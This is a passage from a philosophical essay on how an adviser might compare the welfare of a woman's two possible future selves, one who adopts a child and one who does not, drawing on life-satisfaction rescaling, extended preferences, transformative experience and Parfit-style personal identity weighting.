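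Having a child probably doesn't change how dark a circle looks, so the adviser could safely use such questions with C and N. But the correction would miss a change that affected only how C rates lives, such as a new idea of the best possible life. Vignettes about life satisfaction might detect that change, but they would bring back the problem of different readings.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses major life events to check whether the life satisfaction scale has kept the same meaning over time. In about 650,000 observations from a German survey between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, on reported life satisfaction fell by about 35 per cent. If these events affected people just as much at the end as at the beginning, each step on the scale at the end must represent about one and a half of the original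 steps (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

Harrison's method treats the effect of an event as a fixed interval, so it can determine the scale's unit but not its zero. The method fails if the event has come to matter more or less. Harrison allows for people's ages and for how common each event is, since losing a job may hurt less when many neighbours are also out of work. The adviser would have to make a similar allowance for C, who might find unemployment much worse than N would because she has a child to support.

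### Ratings of a remembered life

C and N were both once Simone, so each can rate Simone's life on the scale she uses now. If Simone recorded her own ratings at the time, the adviser can compare them with C's and N's to see how far each woman's scale has moved.

Prati and Senik apply this idea to whole countries. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample looked back five years and rated their lives at that time 5.92. To find out how much of such a gap comes from poor memory, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to recall how they had felt just two weeks before, too recently for their scales to have changed much. The recalled ratings were 0.12 too low on average. Prati and Senik assume this error stays the same over longer periods and attribute the rest of the gap to people judging their lives by stricter standards than before.

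One comparison can't determine both the stretch and the shift, so Prati and Senik calculate each assuming the other didn't change. In the first calculation, American life satisfaction is about 2.5 times as high in 2008 as in 1959, and in the second it is about twice as high. For both, they assume that people didn't adapt at all, and they think the truth is probably between these results and the flat trend in the original ratings.

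Prati and Senik also looked at childbirth, the event in these surveys closest to Simone's choice. In German data from the 1980s with 936 births, people's ratings fell by 0.15 points after a birth. Correcting for a stretched scale turned this into a rise of 0.20, and correcting for a shifted scale gave a rise of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In a British survey, both corrections gave a rise of about 5 points out of 100, but only 28 people in it had had a child. When Prati and Senik assumed larger errors of memory, the benefit shrank and could even become a loss. So whether parenthood appears to make people better or worse off depends partly on how well they remember life without a child.

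Prati and Senik offer some evidence that their correction improves the ratings. They asked the British participants directly whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago. The answers correlated at 0.34 with the change in ordinary ratings, and at 0.53 or 0.60 with the corrected change. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the direct question also depends on how people remember the previous year.

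With two remembered periods, the adviser could find the stretch and the shift. Suppose Simone once rated a bad year at 5 and a good year at 7, using the same scale, and C now rates those years at 4 and 5. Then 5 = 4 × stretch + shift and 7 = 5 × stretch + shift, so the stretch is 2 and the shift is −3. C's present life, which she rates at 7, would be 11 on Simone's scale. The result can exceed 10 because C may be living better than Simone thought possible. The adviser could do the same for N and then compare the two women. But if C had remembered the good year as slightly better and rated it at 6 instead of 5, her present life would be only 8 on Simone's scale, so a small error of memory could change the advice.

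### Forecasting one's future tastes

Simone would rate both future lives on her present scale, so the adviser wouldn't have to match two different scales. She would be predicting how satisfied each future woman will be, which is different from choosing which one she would rather be. If her predictions were correct, the adviser could compare her two numbers directly.

People's forecasts have known faults. Prati and Senik report that in surveys in many countries, people expect to be happier in the future than they are now and remember being less happy in the past, even though average happiness stays much the same.

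In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people also underestimate how much they will change. In several studies with more than 19,000 participants, they asked some people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change over the next ten. People typically reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. Participants in one study would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. If Simone makes this mistake, she will imagine both C and N as too much like her present self, and therefore as too much like each other.

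Part of the gap could come from memory, since people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Harris and Busseri (2019) tracked people's life satisfaction over three survey waves. People remembered more improvement than their earlier ratings showed, and they did not underestimate how much their satisfaction would change. This doesn't refute the findings about tastes, but it makes the illusion less general than its name suggests.

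Predicting no change can also be reasonable. Someone who is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less should predict no change on average, even if she is certain to change. Simone can't justify predicting no change as easily, because she knows roughly which way having a child would change her.

Even an accurate forecast can be confused with a present wish. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a well-off person, X, who would put spending before saving if they became poor, but who says today, "If I were poor, I would put saving first." X might also say that a poor X would ask their personal accountant for advice, but Armstrong sets this answer aside because it is wrong about what poverty is like.

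Neither of the other two preferences, for spending or for saving, is clearly X's real one. X doesn't yet have the preference for spending, and it might depend on whether X became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. X prefers saving now, but if someone held X to that, a poor X might resent the decisions of a richer self.

Suppose Simone says, "If I had a child, I would still put my work first." If she is predicting what she would want, her statement is evidence about C, and it will be wrong if C wants more time at home. But she may mean that she wants to be a mother who puts her work first. That is one of her present values, and C's disagreement wouldn't show that it was a mistake. How much it counts depends on how much authority the present self should have. The adviser should therefore ask her separately what she thinks she would want if she had a child and what she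 now wants for herself in that situation.

### Three doubts about comparing happiness

Baumann thinks some obstacles would remain even if both women reported their happiness honestly. One is that people may differ in how happy or unhappy they can be. A severe lack of sleep, for example, might narrow someone's range. If an event brought C close to her upper limit and left N well below hers, C still might not be happier than N.

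There is evidence that people's idea of the upper limit changes. When Prati and Senik asked Americans about their idea of the best possible life, 42 per cent said it was higher than five years earlier and 20 per cent said it was lower. But this concerns how people rate their lives, so we can infer little from it about how much happiness they can feel. Different limits also don't rule out comparison if something connects the two ranges, such as a shared memory of Simone's life. Baumann himself supposes that N might be able to reach degrees of happiness that C can't, which places both women on one scale.

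He also suggests that people differ in how many degrees of happiness they can distinguish. One woman might recognise only five, from "very bad" to "super", and another fifteen. Barrington Leigh (2024) found something similar in surveys, where some people use only a few of the available numbers. Education predicts this habit better than income does, and ignoring the habit has made the benefits of education look small or even negative.

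Coarse answers can therefore bias a comparison, but Barrington Leigh's model can estimate what people would have answered on the full scale. If N's five levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 10, rounding would move her answer by at most 1.25 points. That could hide the difference between a 7 and an 8, but not between a 3 and an 8. Baumann could reply that N's feelings come in only five degrees, so there is no finer answer to recover. Even then, N could compare very different levels.

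Baumann's most serious doubt is about which standard to judge a life by. Many people would say that Ludwig Wittgenstein was unhappy for much of his life, but he reportedly called it "wonderful" at the end. If there are several equally legitimate standards of a good life, C and N could each be right, by her own standard, that she is happier than the other.

Darker circles and better memories would not resolve this disagreement. Prati and Senik acknowledge that having a child can change what people think the best possible life contains, rather than how high they set it. People may share many standards, and Lacey and colleagues found no overall difference in how patients and healthy people used the scale for the 25 conditions. But the patients ranked their own disease differently, and C and N are likely to disagree in the same way about the lives they actually lead.

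The adviser could reduce the role of standards by asking how C and N feel during the day instead of how they judge their lives. Harrison cites Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's argument that rescaling should affect life satisfaction but not reports of feelings. They found that people's circumstances had similar effects on both, and took this as a sign of little rescaling. But if C often felt tired and anxious and still thought her life deeply worthwhile, the adviser would have to decide whether her feelings or her judgement mattered more, and C and N might disagree about that too.

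## Hypothetical choices between whole lives

Each rating describes only one life, so comparing C's rating with N's requires working out how their uses of the scale correspond. The adviser could avoid this by asking one person, Simone, to compare both lives: "Would you rather be C, bringing up a child and working part-time, or N, with no child and half the year abroad?" Her answer would express an *extended preference*, a preference between being one self in one situation and being a different self in a different situation.

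Harsanyi called these preferences empathetic and used them to compare the welfare of different people. Pettigrew asks whether the same method could compare the selves of one person. The respondent has to imagine having C's tastes as well as C's circumstances. Simone would be answering the wrong question if she imagined being woken at five by a toddler but kept her present tastes.

### From gambles to a common scale

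Suppose N's worst life is at 0 on her own scale and her best is at 1. The adviser offers Simone a choice between being C in C's worst life for certain and a gamble that would make her N, in either N's best life or N's worst. He adjusts the odds until she has no preference. If this happens when the gamble gives a 20 per cent chance of N's best life, C's worst life is at 0.2 on N's scale. He then does the same with C's best life, and Simone is indifferent at 90 per cent. These two matches convert the whole of C's scale:

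C's position on N's scale = 0.2 + 0.7 × C's own utility

If C's life would be worth 0.8 to C, it would be worth 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 on N's scale. N's life would be worth 0.6 on that scale, so Simone should have the child.

If Simone thinks C's best life is better than any life N could have, no gamble between N's lives will match it. The adviser can instead ask what chance of C's best life, with N's worst life as the alternative, would be as good as N's best life for certain. If she says 80 per cent, C's best life has a value of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 on a scale where N's worst life is 0 and N's best is 1.

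The one strict condition of Harsanyi's method is that Simone's comparisons between C's lives must agree with C's own preferences, including those between gambles. C puts working full-time at 0.7 on her own scale, so Simone must put it at 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.69 on N's scale. If Simone puts it at 0.5 because she would hate to leave a child with a nanny, she has replaced C's taste with her own. The adviser needs this third question to catch the mistake, because a straight line will fit any two answers.

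N could answer the same questions. Suppose she puts C's worst life at 0.1 and C's best at 0.6.

| Respondent | C's worst life | C's best life | C's 0.8 on N's scale | N's life | Better life | Savings for C / N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.60 | C | 33 / 67 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | N | 20 / 80 |

The savings column is again based on even odds and equal importance weights. Both respondents think N would gain more from each step up her scale, but they disagree about which woman would be better off. Neither has broken Harsanyi's condition, since both can follow C's preferences among C's lives. The method therefore gives the adviser a unit and a zero, but a different pair for each person he asks.

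Simone's answer about C's best life affects the result four times as much as her answer about C's worst life, because C's life is close to the best one she could have. Simone would have been torn if she had put C's best life at 0.7 instead of 0.9. The adviser can make the result depend less on this one answer by also asking about the life C would probably lead.

Harsanyi also assumed that gambles measure the size of gains in welfare. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers this debatable, because people may be cautious about risking their welfare. Suppose Simone is cautious in this way, and the true level of welfare is the square of each number inferred from her gambles. C's 0.76 becomes 0.58 and N's 0.6 becomes 0.36, so C is still better off. But the gap between C's worst and best lives is now 0.77 times N's gap instead of 0.7 times, and the adviser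 can no longer use the gambles alone to work out how to split the savings.

### Whether Simone can imagine being C

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* gives a reason to doubt that Simone can answer these questions at all. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what a new kind of experience is like, which she could only learn by having it, and also changes something deep about her, such as her core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all about the physics of colour and still not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, Simone may know all about mothers without knowing what it would be like to be C.

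According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience, Paul later distinguished two kinds of empathy. Simone uses affective empathy when she imagines her present self in a future scene, and cognitive empathy when she imagines the scene as her future self would see it, with that self's preferences. Harsanyi's method requires cognitive empathy, which Paul thinks people can't achieve with a future self so different from their present one. Pettigrew also isn't sure he could make some of these comparisons, such as whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child had lost their job.

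Several philosophers have replied that parenthood is less mysterious than has been claimed. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting and raising a cat, and Nathaniel Sharadin about being short of sleep and money. Amy Kind argues that parenthood differs from an evening's babysitting only in being harder to imagine, and that a person with a good imagination can work up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly blames much of the difficulty on poor imagination, which leads people to overlook details. For example, people imagining a giraffe drinking coffee overlook that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach.

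Paul replies to Harman that someone who learned what parenthood is like by caring for a sibling has already had the transformative experience. That would help the adviser, who could look for respondents like her. But the familiar parts of parenthood are probably not the ones that change C's preferences. Simone can imagine being tired more easily than loving a particular child so much that she no longer minds the tiredness.

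She might not need to imagine it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can say what the experience is like. It would be reasonable to look. Pettigrew applies the same idea to adoption by treating a person's future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose 30 per cent of parents value parenthood at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. Someone who takes these figures as her own odds, and is sure that her application would succeed, should value applying at

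0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

Paul objects that a person who chose like this would be alienated from her own decision, because she would be relying on facts about other people. Pettigrew replies that the person uses those facts only as evidence about herself, unlike someone who settles a moral question by copying the majority.

Sarah Moss has a different worry, that such odds may not amount to knowledge. In one example, half of all mothers find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half. Simone may likewise belong to some group for which the general figures are wrong.

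The adviser would lack a common scale even with perfect figures. Pettigrew's sum works only because he stipulates that −12, 3 and 10 are on the same scale as the person's other utilities.

Paul's own solution is for Simone to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, and to set aside whether she would enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this ignores almost everything else she cares about. It would also leave the adviser with nothing to say about how C and N would fare.

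### What it means to prefer being someone else

Adler imagines asking Sue Dean, born in 1980, whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. If nobody could have been born centuries before they actually were, the question is also odd because Sue could have been neither. Simone's question is easier to make sense of because she could become either woman. N can no longer become C, but she once could have.

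Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that even Sue's question makes sense. They start with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but straightens the sack in his trolley only when he realises that he is the one spilling it. "I am making a mess" is a different belief from "John Perry is making a mess", although both are about the same man. Greaves and Lederman think that preferences can be about oneself in the same way. People also often prefer situations they know are not actual, as when someone ill would rather be well. N can therefore prefer being C while knowing that she is N.

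Formally, the respondent ranks pairs, each made up of a possible world and a person in it. In a footnote, Greaves and Lederman suggest that one person with two sets of preferences could count as two individuals for this purpose. That would let the method cover C and N directly.

Even when it makes sense to ask someone which of two lives they would prefer, the answer may not show which life is better for them. Adler's respondent would rather be a criminal who goes to prison than one who escapes, because he thinks crimes deserve punishment. This doesn't mean that the prisoner is better off. Similarly, Simone might prefer being C because a child needs a home. That is a good reason to adopt, but it isn't evidence about C's welfare.

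As a remedy, Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for one person, the respondent says which he would want if he cared only about her. Nobody can care only about Maurice and also only about Jean, so to compare two people Adler asks who is better off. He also assigns each person a single set of tastes, so he doesn't discuss cases like Simone's. But C and N are both Simone, so her sister could care only about Simone and ask which life she would want for her. That question might be better than "Which would you rather be?" at keeping the child's need for a home out of the answer.

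Adler accepts that someone who cares about Simone may overrule her tastes, for example by giving her health more weight than she does. He doesn't require Harsanyi's condition, but he shows how to add it.

Adler's account also explains well-being partly by people's judgements about it. He compares this with colour, where a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman object that these judgements are beliefs, so a theory that reduces welfare to preferences can't use them. This objection matters less to the adviser, who wants evidence about C and N and can use a friend's beliefs as evidence if there is a fact of the matter.

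### When respondents disagree

Harsanyi thought fully informed people would all give the same answers. Their tastes differ because their genes and upbringing differ, so he proposed including those causes in the description of each life. Everyone would then be comparing the same things.

John Broome used an example, which Greaves and Lederman develop, to show what is wrong with this argument. Olga is an academic who values understanding more than money, and Neil is a banker who values money more. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, while Neil would rather be the banker. Both know what caused their tastes, and knowing this doesn't change those tastes. C and N could disagree in the same way, each preferring her own life, including its tastes.

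Olga might go further and break Harsanyi's condition. She may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather hold them as a frustrated academic than as a satisfied banker. Greaves and Lederman see nothing irrational in this preference, but it can lead to a contradiction.

Suppose C and N would each rather live in a city than in a village. Everyone the adviser asks, including C and N, would rather be C in the village than N in the city, and would rather be N in the village than C in the city. If he respects both women's own preferences and everything on which the respondents agree, he gets this ranking:

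C in the city > C in the village > N in the city > N in the village > C in the city

The adviser's comparisons form a circle, which can happen only because each woman overrules the other's liking for cities. He could avoid this by taking the ranking of C's lives from C alone and asking other people only for the two matches between the scales. But if a respondent would have overruled C, the result will depend on which two of C's lives the adviser asks about.

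Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences cannot be what makes one person better off than another. If respondents can overrule a person's preferences about her own life, the theory no longer measures her welfare by what she prefers. If respondents can't overrule those preferences but can still disagree when comparing different people, very few lives will be comparable. And if full information and perfect rationality would make everyone agree, that is because rational people's preferences match the facts about welfare. But under the theory, those facts are supposed to come from rational people's preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people partly by their having true beliefs about arithmetic.

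The adviser could still use the answers as evidence, but he needs some way to combine them. Adler suggests the *Pooling Rule*, under which one life is at least as good as another only if every respondent ranks it at least as high. Simone puts C's life at 0.76 on N's scale and N puts it at 0.50, so the rule doesn't rank the two lives if N's own life is at 0.6. If N's life were at 0.4, both would agree that C was better off. The rule treats all respondents equally and never contradicts a unanimous judgement. But Greaves and Lederman point out that one respondent who thinks education is bad for people is enough to stop a life with more of it from counting as better. Adler acknowledges that his rule may leave too many lives unranked.

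Averaging would always produce a verdict. The average of 0.76 and 0.50 is 0.63, which favours C. But this gives N's and Simone's answers equal weight, and C would lose if Simone's had less than about 38 per cent of the weight. The adviser therefore has to decide how much each respondent should count before using the average to decide how much each future self should count.

The average also depends on which scale the adviser uses. Suppose N's life were at 0.62 instead of 0.6. On N's scale, C's life would rank higher, at 0.63 to 0.62. But he could equally well convert N's life to C's scale, where Simone's answers put it at 0.6 and N's answers put it at 1.04. The average is 0.82, so N's life would rank above C's, which is at 0.8.

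### Experiments on choices that change the chooser

In two online studies of how people approach such questions, researchers asked participants to imagine choosing between five minutes of petting a puppy and five minutes of mildly painful electric shock. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65. In the first study, a button would make the puppy 20 points more pleasant for those five minutes, and 71 per cent said they would press it. In the second, the button would make the shock 20 points more pleasant than the puppy, and only 31 of 64 people (48 per cent) said they would press it.

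Someone who judged each experience entirely by the tastes of the person having it would have pressed the second button, because a shock worth 90 is better than a puppy worth 70. But her present self rates the same shock at −65. Someone who gave her present tastes about 13 per cent of the weight would be undecided, since 0.87 × 90 − 0.13 × 65 is about 70. The even split could mean that most people give their present tastes about that much weight, or that some give them none and others a great deal. Some may just dislike having their preferences altered.

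Another study by the same researchers suggests that this dislike is common. They described a device that would make people happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. Of 107 people, 54 chose no change, 30 chose more happiness and 23 chose more intelligence. Those who gave up intelligence tended to think that losing it would change them less. If Simone answers Harsanyi's questions in the same way, she will favour whichever woman seems more like her, even if that woman would be no better off.

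Other studies have tested whether people care what a new life would be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, asked participants how they would decide whether to have a child, become a vampire or live on Earth under alien rule. They rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, also asked 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 the question about having a child.

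| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

What parenthood would feel like ranked fourth both times, with about a sixth of the total. Reuter and Messerli conclude that it is often much less important than Paul supposes, so people can decide rationally without knowing it.

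Chituc and colleagues think people may give it a low rating because they can't assess it in advance. A novice buying a diamond may consider only its size because he can't judge clarity, but he would care about clarity if someone taught him to judge it. They therefore asked participants whether they would take a 24-hour trip to a possible future in which they were parents, and come back with vivid memories of it. Of the 100 participants, 76 said yes, and 91 per cent of those would pay to go. The median offer was $150, but a few very large offers, up to $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who wanted children but were unsure, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those certain they didn't want any.

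This is good evidence that people want to know what parenthood is like, especially when they are undecided, but it doesn't show that they would judge it well afterwards. Simone might spend her day in the future with C's preferences or as a tired visitor with her own, and the question doesn't specify which. None of these experiments asked people to match one self's life with a gamble on another's, so they give the adviser no unit or zero.

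### A study that could narrow the weight

The adoption agency that draws lots would be a good place to collect such matches. Researchers could interview applicants before the draw and again five years later. They would first use ordinary gambles to find each applicant's own utility function over a common list of lives. They would then ask her to match typical lives of successful applicants with gambles on the lives of unsuccessful ones, and vice versa. A third match in each direction would show whether she was following the tastes of the woman she was imagining.

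Half of the applicants, chosen at random, would say which woman they would rather be. The others would say which life they would want for a sister if they cared only about her. If the two groups answered differently, that would suggest that moral reasons, or attachment to their present selves, were affecting the answers of at least one group.

The researchers could also have some applicants spend several weekends with adoptive families and with contented childless couples before answering. If these applicants agreed with one another more than the rest did, ignorance probably explained part of the disagreement. If they disagreed just as much, they might have different values, like Olga and Neil, or the visits might have taught them too little. Chituc and colleagues propose a related test of whether people, after their imagined trip, give more weight to what parenthood is like.

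The second interview would show how much living each life makes people favour it. Suppose that before the draw, applicants put a typical mother's life at 0.65 on the scale of a typical childless applicant. Five years later, the mothers put it at 0.8 and the childless women at 0.5. Because the agency drew lots, the difference must come from what happened afterwards, but it would not show which group was right. The mothers have learned about motherhood and may have forgotten what they liked about their old lives, while the childless women remember those lives better and know less about the alternative.

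The study could still narrow the range. If every well-informed respondent put C's life between 0.66 and 0.78 on N's scale, they would all rank it above N's 0.6. If their answers also put C's unit between 0.55 and 0.8 of N's, C's share of the savings should be between 23 and 39 per cent.

To use these results, the adviser would have to assume that Simone is a typical applicant and that the gambles measure gains in welfare. He would also have to assume that C and N have equal importance weights and that the respondents' answers contain no hidden importance weights. This last assumption could fail, because someone who thinks a future self matters more if she keeps her present character may say she would rather be that woman without thinking her any better off. How much agreement among respondents counts as evidence also depends on its cause. In a town where nearly everyone admires mothers, people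 might agree about C because they all grew up with the same ideal.

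## Personal identity as a source of weights

The adviser can at best use ratings, matched intervals and hypothetical choices to learn how well off C and N would be. They don't give him importance weights, which specify how much each woman's welfare should count. Some philosophers look for these weights in personal identity. Simone has a special reason to care about C and N because either of them would be her. If one would be more closely related to the present Simone, perhaps that woman's welfare should count for more.

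### Theories that give a tie

In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Derek Parfit sorts theories of identity into two groups. On the Simple View, being the same person is an all-or-nothing fact, separate from any continuity of mind or body. People who believe in souls often hold this view. On the Complex View, which Parfit accepts, being the same person consists only of those continuities, much as a nation survives through continuities of people, territory, culture and politics.

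If a person is identified by her soul, as one version of the Simple View holds, then C and N are equally Simone, because she would keep her soul whether or not she had a child. The usual versions of the Complex View give the same result. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes, *Can you be selfish without a self?*, describe two. Under the physical criterion, a future person is Simone if she has Simone's brain and body, continuous over time, as both C and N would. Under the psychological criterion, she is Simone if a chain of strong psychological connections links the two. Simone would keep nearly all of the previous day's beliefs, habits and plans on every day of either life, so the chain would link her to both C and N, however much they had changed by the end of it.

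A tie doesn't prove that the weights should be equal, because something other than identity might favour one woman. But when there is a tie, settling the theory of identity may not help the adviser much. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, argue that economists must know what makes someone the same person over time before choosing between that person's conflicting selves. They consider rules for making this choice, such as siding with the present self or with the majority, and find them all arbitrary. They also report that philosophers have reached no consensus on identity over time. Even if philosophers agreed on one of the criteria above, C and N would both meet it.

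Parfit came to think that identity was not what mattered. Jeff McMahan retells Parfit's main example in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies. He would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, but both succeed, and he can't be two people. Parfit concludes that the man has ceased to exist but has kept most of what matters to him in survival. On this view, he should care about the relations that normally make up identity, such as memory and intention.

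Moore and Gottlieb set out two positions that Parfit considers. On the Extreme View, nothing justifies special concern for one's future selves, and C and N have no more claim on Simone than strangers do, so they tie again. On the Moderate View, the psychological relations do justify special concern, which should probably shrink as those relations weaken. Only this view could give C and N different weights.

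### Parfit's argument and temporal neutrality

The traditional view of prudence is temporal neutrality, which requires a person to care equally about all parts of her life. Henry Sidgwick, its best-known defender, thought that his feelings in a year should matter to him as much as his feelings in a minute, if he could be equally sure of both. He also thought this was part of the common idea of rationality. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, replies that most people have strong preferences that conflict with temporal neutrality.

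Parfit grants Sidgwick that distance in time is no reason to care less, and argues for unequal concern on other grounds:

1. A person has reason to care about her future because it is hers.
2. Its being hers consists in psychological relations between her now and her later.
3. One of these relations is *connectedness*, the sharing of memories, intentions, character, tastes and so on, and it comes in degrees.
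4. It is not irrational to treat an important relation as mattering less where it is weaker.
5. So it is not irrational for her to care less about parts of her future to which she is less connected.

Most people who resist this argument reject the second premise, because they hold the Simple View. The fourth premise is hard to deny. We think a slight friendship matters less than a close one, and Parfit says the same about degrees of complicity, relevance and progress.

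The discount depends on how much a person changes rather than on how much time passes. Parfit thinks he may be as closely connected to himself in five years as to himself in five minutes, though not to himself in fifty years. The argument therefore also applies to alternative selves. C and N would be alive in the same years, but if C kept less of Simone's character and plans than N did, Simone could rationally care less about C.

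Defenders of neutrality share the first premise. They add that all parts of a person's future are equally hers, and conclude that she should care about them all equally. In Simone's case, the reply would be that C's life and N's life would be equally hers.

Parfit answers with an analogy to relatives. In one sense, his cousins are as much his relatives as his children are, and so are the birds outside his window, since they share distant ancestors with him. It doesn't follow that he should leave them all equal shares of his money, because some relatives are closer than others. Similarly, "equally hers" describes a person's relation to herself, which has no degrees, but what matters is the relation between the person at one time and at another, which does have degrees. He concedes that the reply he is answering would be a good one on the Simple View.

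Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, offers a different defence, based on compensation. A person who makes a sacrifice now for their own greater good later gets something back, whereas someone sacrificed for a stranger does not. This justifies saving for old age, but it doesn't work between C and N. If Simone puts money aside for N and then becomes C, she gets nothing back. At best she has made a sensible bet, like someone who insures a house that never burns down.

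Brink also points out that equal concern doesn't require equal treatment. If a person will get more out of each pound in the prime of her life, a neutral planner should spend more then. In the same way, N could get most of Simone's savings with the same importance weight as C, because N's unit is larger.

In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues, without relying on identity, that present and future selves have equal moral worth because both are agents and a self's place in time doesn't affect its worth. Nobody knows which of many possible selves will exist, so the present self should protect what any of them would need, such as health, education and income. A young athlete, for example, should also get an education outside sport. Simone could follow this advice by keeping part of her savings in an account that either woman could use, but she would still have to decide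 how to divide the rest and which woman to become.

Parfit also doesn't give a rule for setting weights, since he argues only that discounting is *permitted*. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still care equally about her whole life, on the ground that real lives always contain enough connectedness. He makes an exception for imaginary cases with hardly any connection. If he is right, Simone may weight C and N differently or equally.

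### Whether connectedness should discount welfare

McMahan gives connectedness a more definite role. In his account of *time-relative interests*, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and the strength of the psychological relations between her present self and the future self who receives it. A fetus that dies late in pregnancy loses a whole lifetime, but on this account its interest in that lifetime is weak, because it has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would have become.

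Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, discusses a case that McMahan uses to support the discount. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years, but it would erase her memories and radically change her character and values. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that she should take it. If all the years were equally good, choosing five years over sixty would mean giving the changed self less than a twelfth of the weight given to the unchanged self.

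Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment, and offers other explanations for why some wouldn't. They may think a life broken into two unrelated parts is worse as a whole. Or they may think it reasonable to favour the goals they have now, such as finishing a project or spending time with people they love while they still remember them.

To separate these explanations, Podgorski imagines Jekyll, who needs a painful operation next week and a pill that will take away his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. With a weight of a twelfth, the two hours would count as only ten minutes, so he should choose the longer operation, which seems clearly wrong.

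The example is persuasive about pain, and C's pain should surely count as much as N's, but it is less persuasive about projects. Podgorski imagines a future self who still loves philosophy but has also taken up competitive underwater hockey. A person might feel alienated by having to make sacrifices for the hockey, but not for the philosophy. How far she identifies with a concern depends on the concern, not on how much she has in common overall with the self who will have it. So if Simone wants to discount anything, a single weight for everything in C's life is too crude. She might give full weight to C's health and less to C's wish to live near a particular school.

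Discounting for weak connections also has awkward consequences when applied between people. Podgorski points out that people share beliefs and values with others, and that it would be morally suspect to allow more suffering because the victims didn't share our beliefs and values. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, considers our overlap with close friends and relatives. If they share in and shape our mental lives, our reasons to care about them may resemble our reasons to care about ourselves. Simone's sister could then have a stronger claim on her than C does.

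### Pettigrew's use of connectedness

Pettigrew applies Parfit's idea to changing values. He starts from a problem with equal weights, which can favor adapting to bad circumstances over improving them, a result he finds intolerable. Suppose someone in an oppressive society values her life at 2. She could campaign for reform, which would raise the value of her life to 4 by her unchanged standards, or she could learn to like the oppression, and her future self would then value her life at 9. If her past, present and future selves count equally, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, and reform scores 4.

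He therefore proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's. Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman supports treating shared values as part of connectedness. The nobleman, a young socialist, makes his wife promise to let his inherited land go to the peasants, even if he later asks her not to. He later becomes bourgeois and asks her not to. Parfit thinks he can't release her from the promise, because in an important sense she made it to somebody else.

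In another version of Aneri's choice, her past and present selves value police work at 2, the police officer she would become values it at 18, and all of these selves value conservation work at 6. She should join the police only if the future officer gets more than a quarter of the weight. Pettigrew thinks Aneri might well give the officer less than that, because the officer would be distant from her in both time and values.

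He measures how far apart two selves' values are by looking only at outcomes the person thinks could happen, so it doesn't matter if they disagree about having George Eliot as the next prime minister. He also likes that extreme preferences reduce a self's weight. The retired Fernando can't win just by wanting more strongly for his children to have the money, because a stronger wish takes him further from the present Fernando.

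That feature looks worse in Simone's case, because the more C loves her child, the further C's values move from Simone's and the less C's happiness counts. The adviser would also need to put Simone's, C's and N's utilities on one scale before he could measure the distances between them. An error in C's unit would then affect her effective weight both directly and through her importance weight.

### Ahmed's objection

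Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that anyone who discounts by connectedness can be led into trades that leave her worse off, because some connections fade faster than others. Suppose memories and character traits each make up half of a person's connectedness, and that half of the memories and a fifth of the traits disappear each day. Connectedness falls to 65 per cent after one day, 44.5 per cent after two and about 32 per cent after three. The share that survives each day rises from 65 per cent to about 68 and then 72 per cent, so she minds a day's delay less when it is further off.

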